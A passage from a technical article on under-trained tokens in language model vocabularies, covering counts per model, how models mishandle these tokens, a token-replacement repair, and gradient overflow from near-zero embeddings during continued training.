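|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | yes | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | no | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | no | 10 / 993 |
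| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | no | 20 / 639 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | no | 556 / 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | no | 2,450 / 2,966 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | yes | 3,161 / 5,117 |

GPT-NeoX has few such tokens, probably because its developers built the vocabulary from the same text they used for training. GPT-J, which reuses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text, has three times as many confirmed ones as GPT-2 XL.

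Gemma 2B has the most such tokens in the table, even though its embeddings are tied. Tying lets training change an unseen token's row, but only to make the token unlikely as an output. The model still learns nothing about what the token means as an input.

### How models respond to them

Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens. Some models produced a different string and then failed to distinguish it from the original, and others produced repetitive text. One token in GPT-4o's vocabulary appeared to make the model end its answer.

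*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example. When asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, a model described a game about building forts. With a space after "fort", the tokenizer produced ordinary tokens and the model correctly described an icon library. The paper also cites reports of similar failures in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

Their counts are much higher, at 17% of the vocabulary for Llama-3.1-8B and 12% for Qwen3.8-27B, but they include every token that the model fails to repeat, spell or measure in characters. A model can miscount the letters in a token that appeared often in training, so these aren't counts of untrained embeddings.

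Their repair replaces each faulty token with smaller tokens that spell the same text and that the model handles correctly. Across ten models, it fixed 85% of the faulty tokens on average without changing any weights. If a token was never seen in training, replacing it moves the input back to coordinates that training used.

Shrinking an unseen token's embedding to zero doesn't make the model respond correctly to that token. In the earlier examples with flat image data, a weight of zero was right because the model should have ignored the unused direction. But a token missing from the training text may still have a meaning, which a zero embedding doesn't represent.

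Near-zero embeddings can also disrupt later training. In an ordinary Transformer, the first layer's attention adds information from earlier tokens, so the signal quickly returns to a normal size. Models such as Mamba instead multiply their summary of earlier text by a factor computed from the current token. If that token's embedding is almost zero, so is the factor, and the signal stays tiny through many layers. Normalization layers, which rescale the signal, can then multiply the gradient by up to 1,000 per layer as it passes back to the embedding.

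Liu and colleagues measured gradients above 10³⁰ in some of these models. Standard training code squares the gradients to limit their overall size, and squares this large overflow to infinity in 32-bit arithmetic. Dividing by infinity then sets every gradient in the batch to zero. This happened on about 20% of steps when Liu and colleagues continued training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text. Limiting the embedding gradients separately preserved these updates and improved predictions on Telugu test text.

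For new models, Liu and colleagues recommend exempting the embeddings from weight decay. An unseen token then keeps its random starting embedding at full length.
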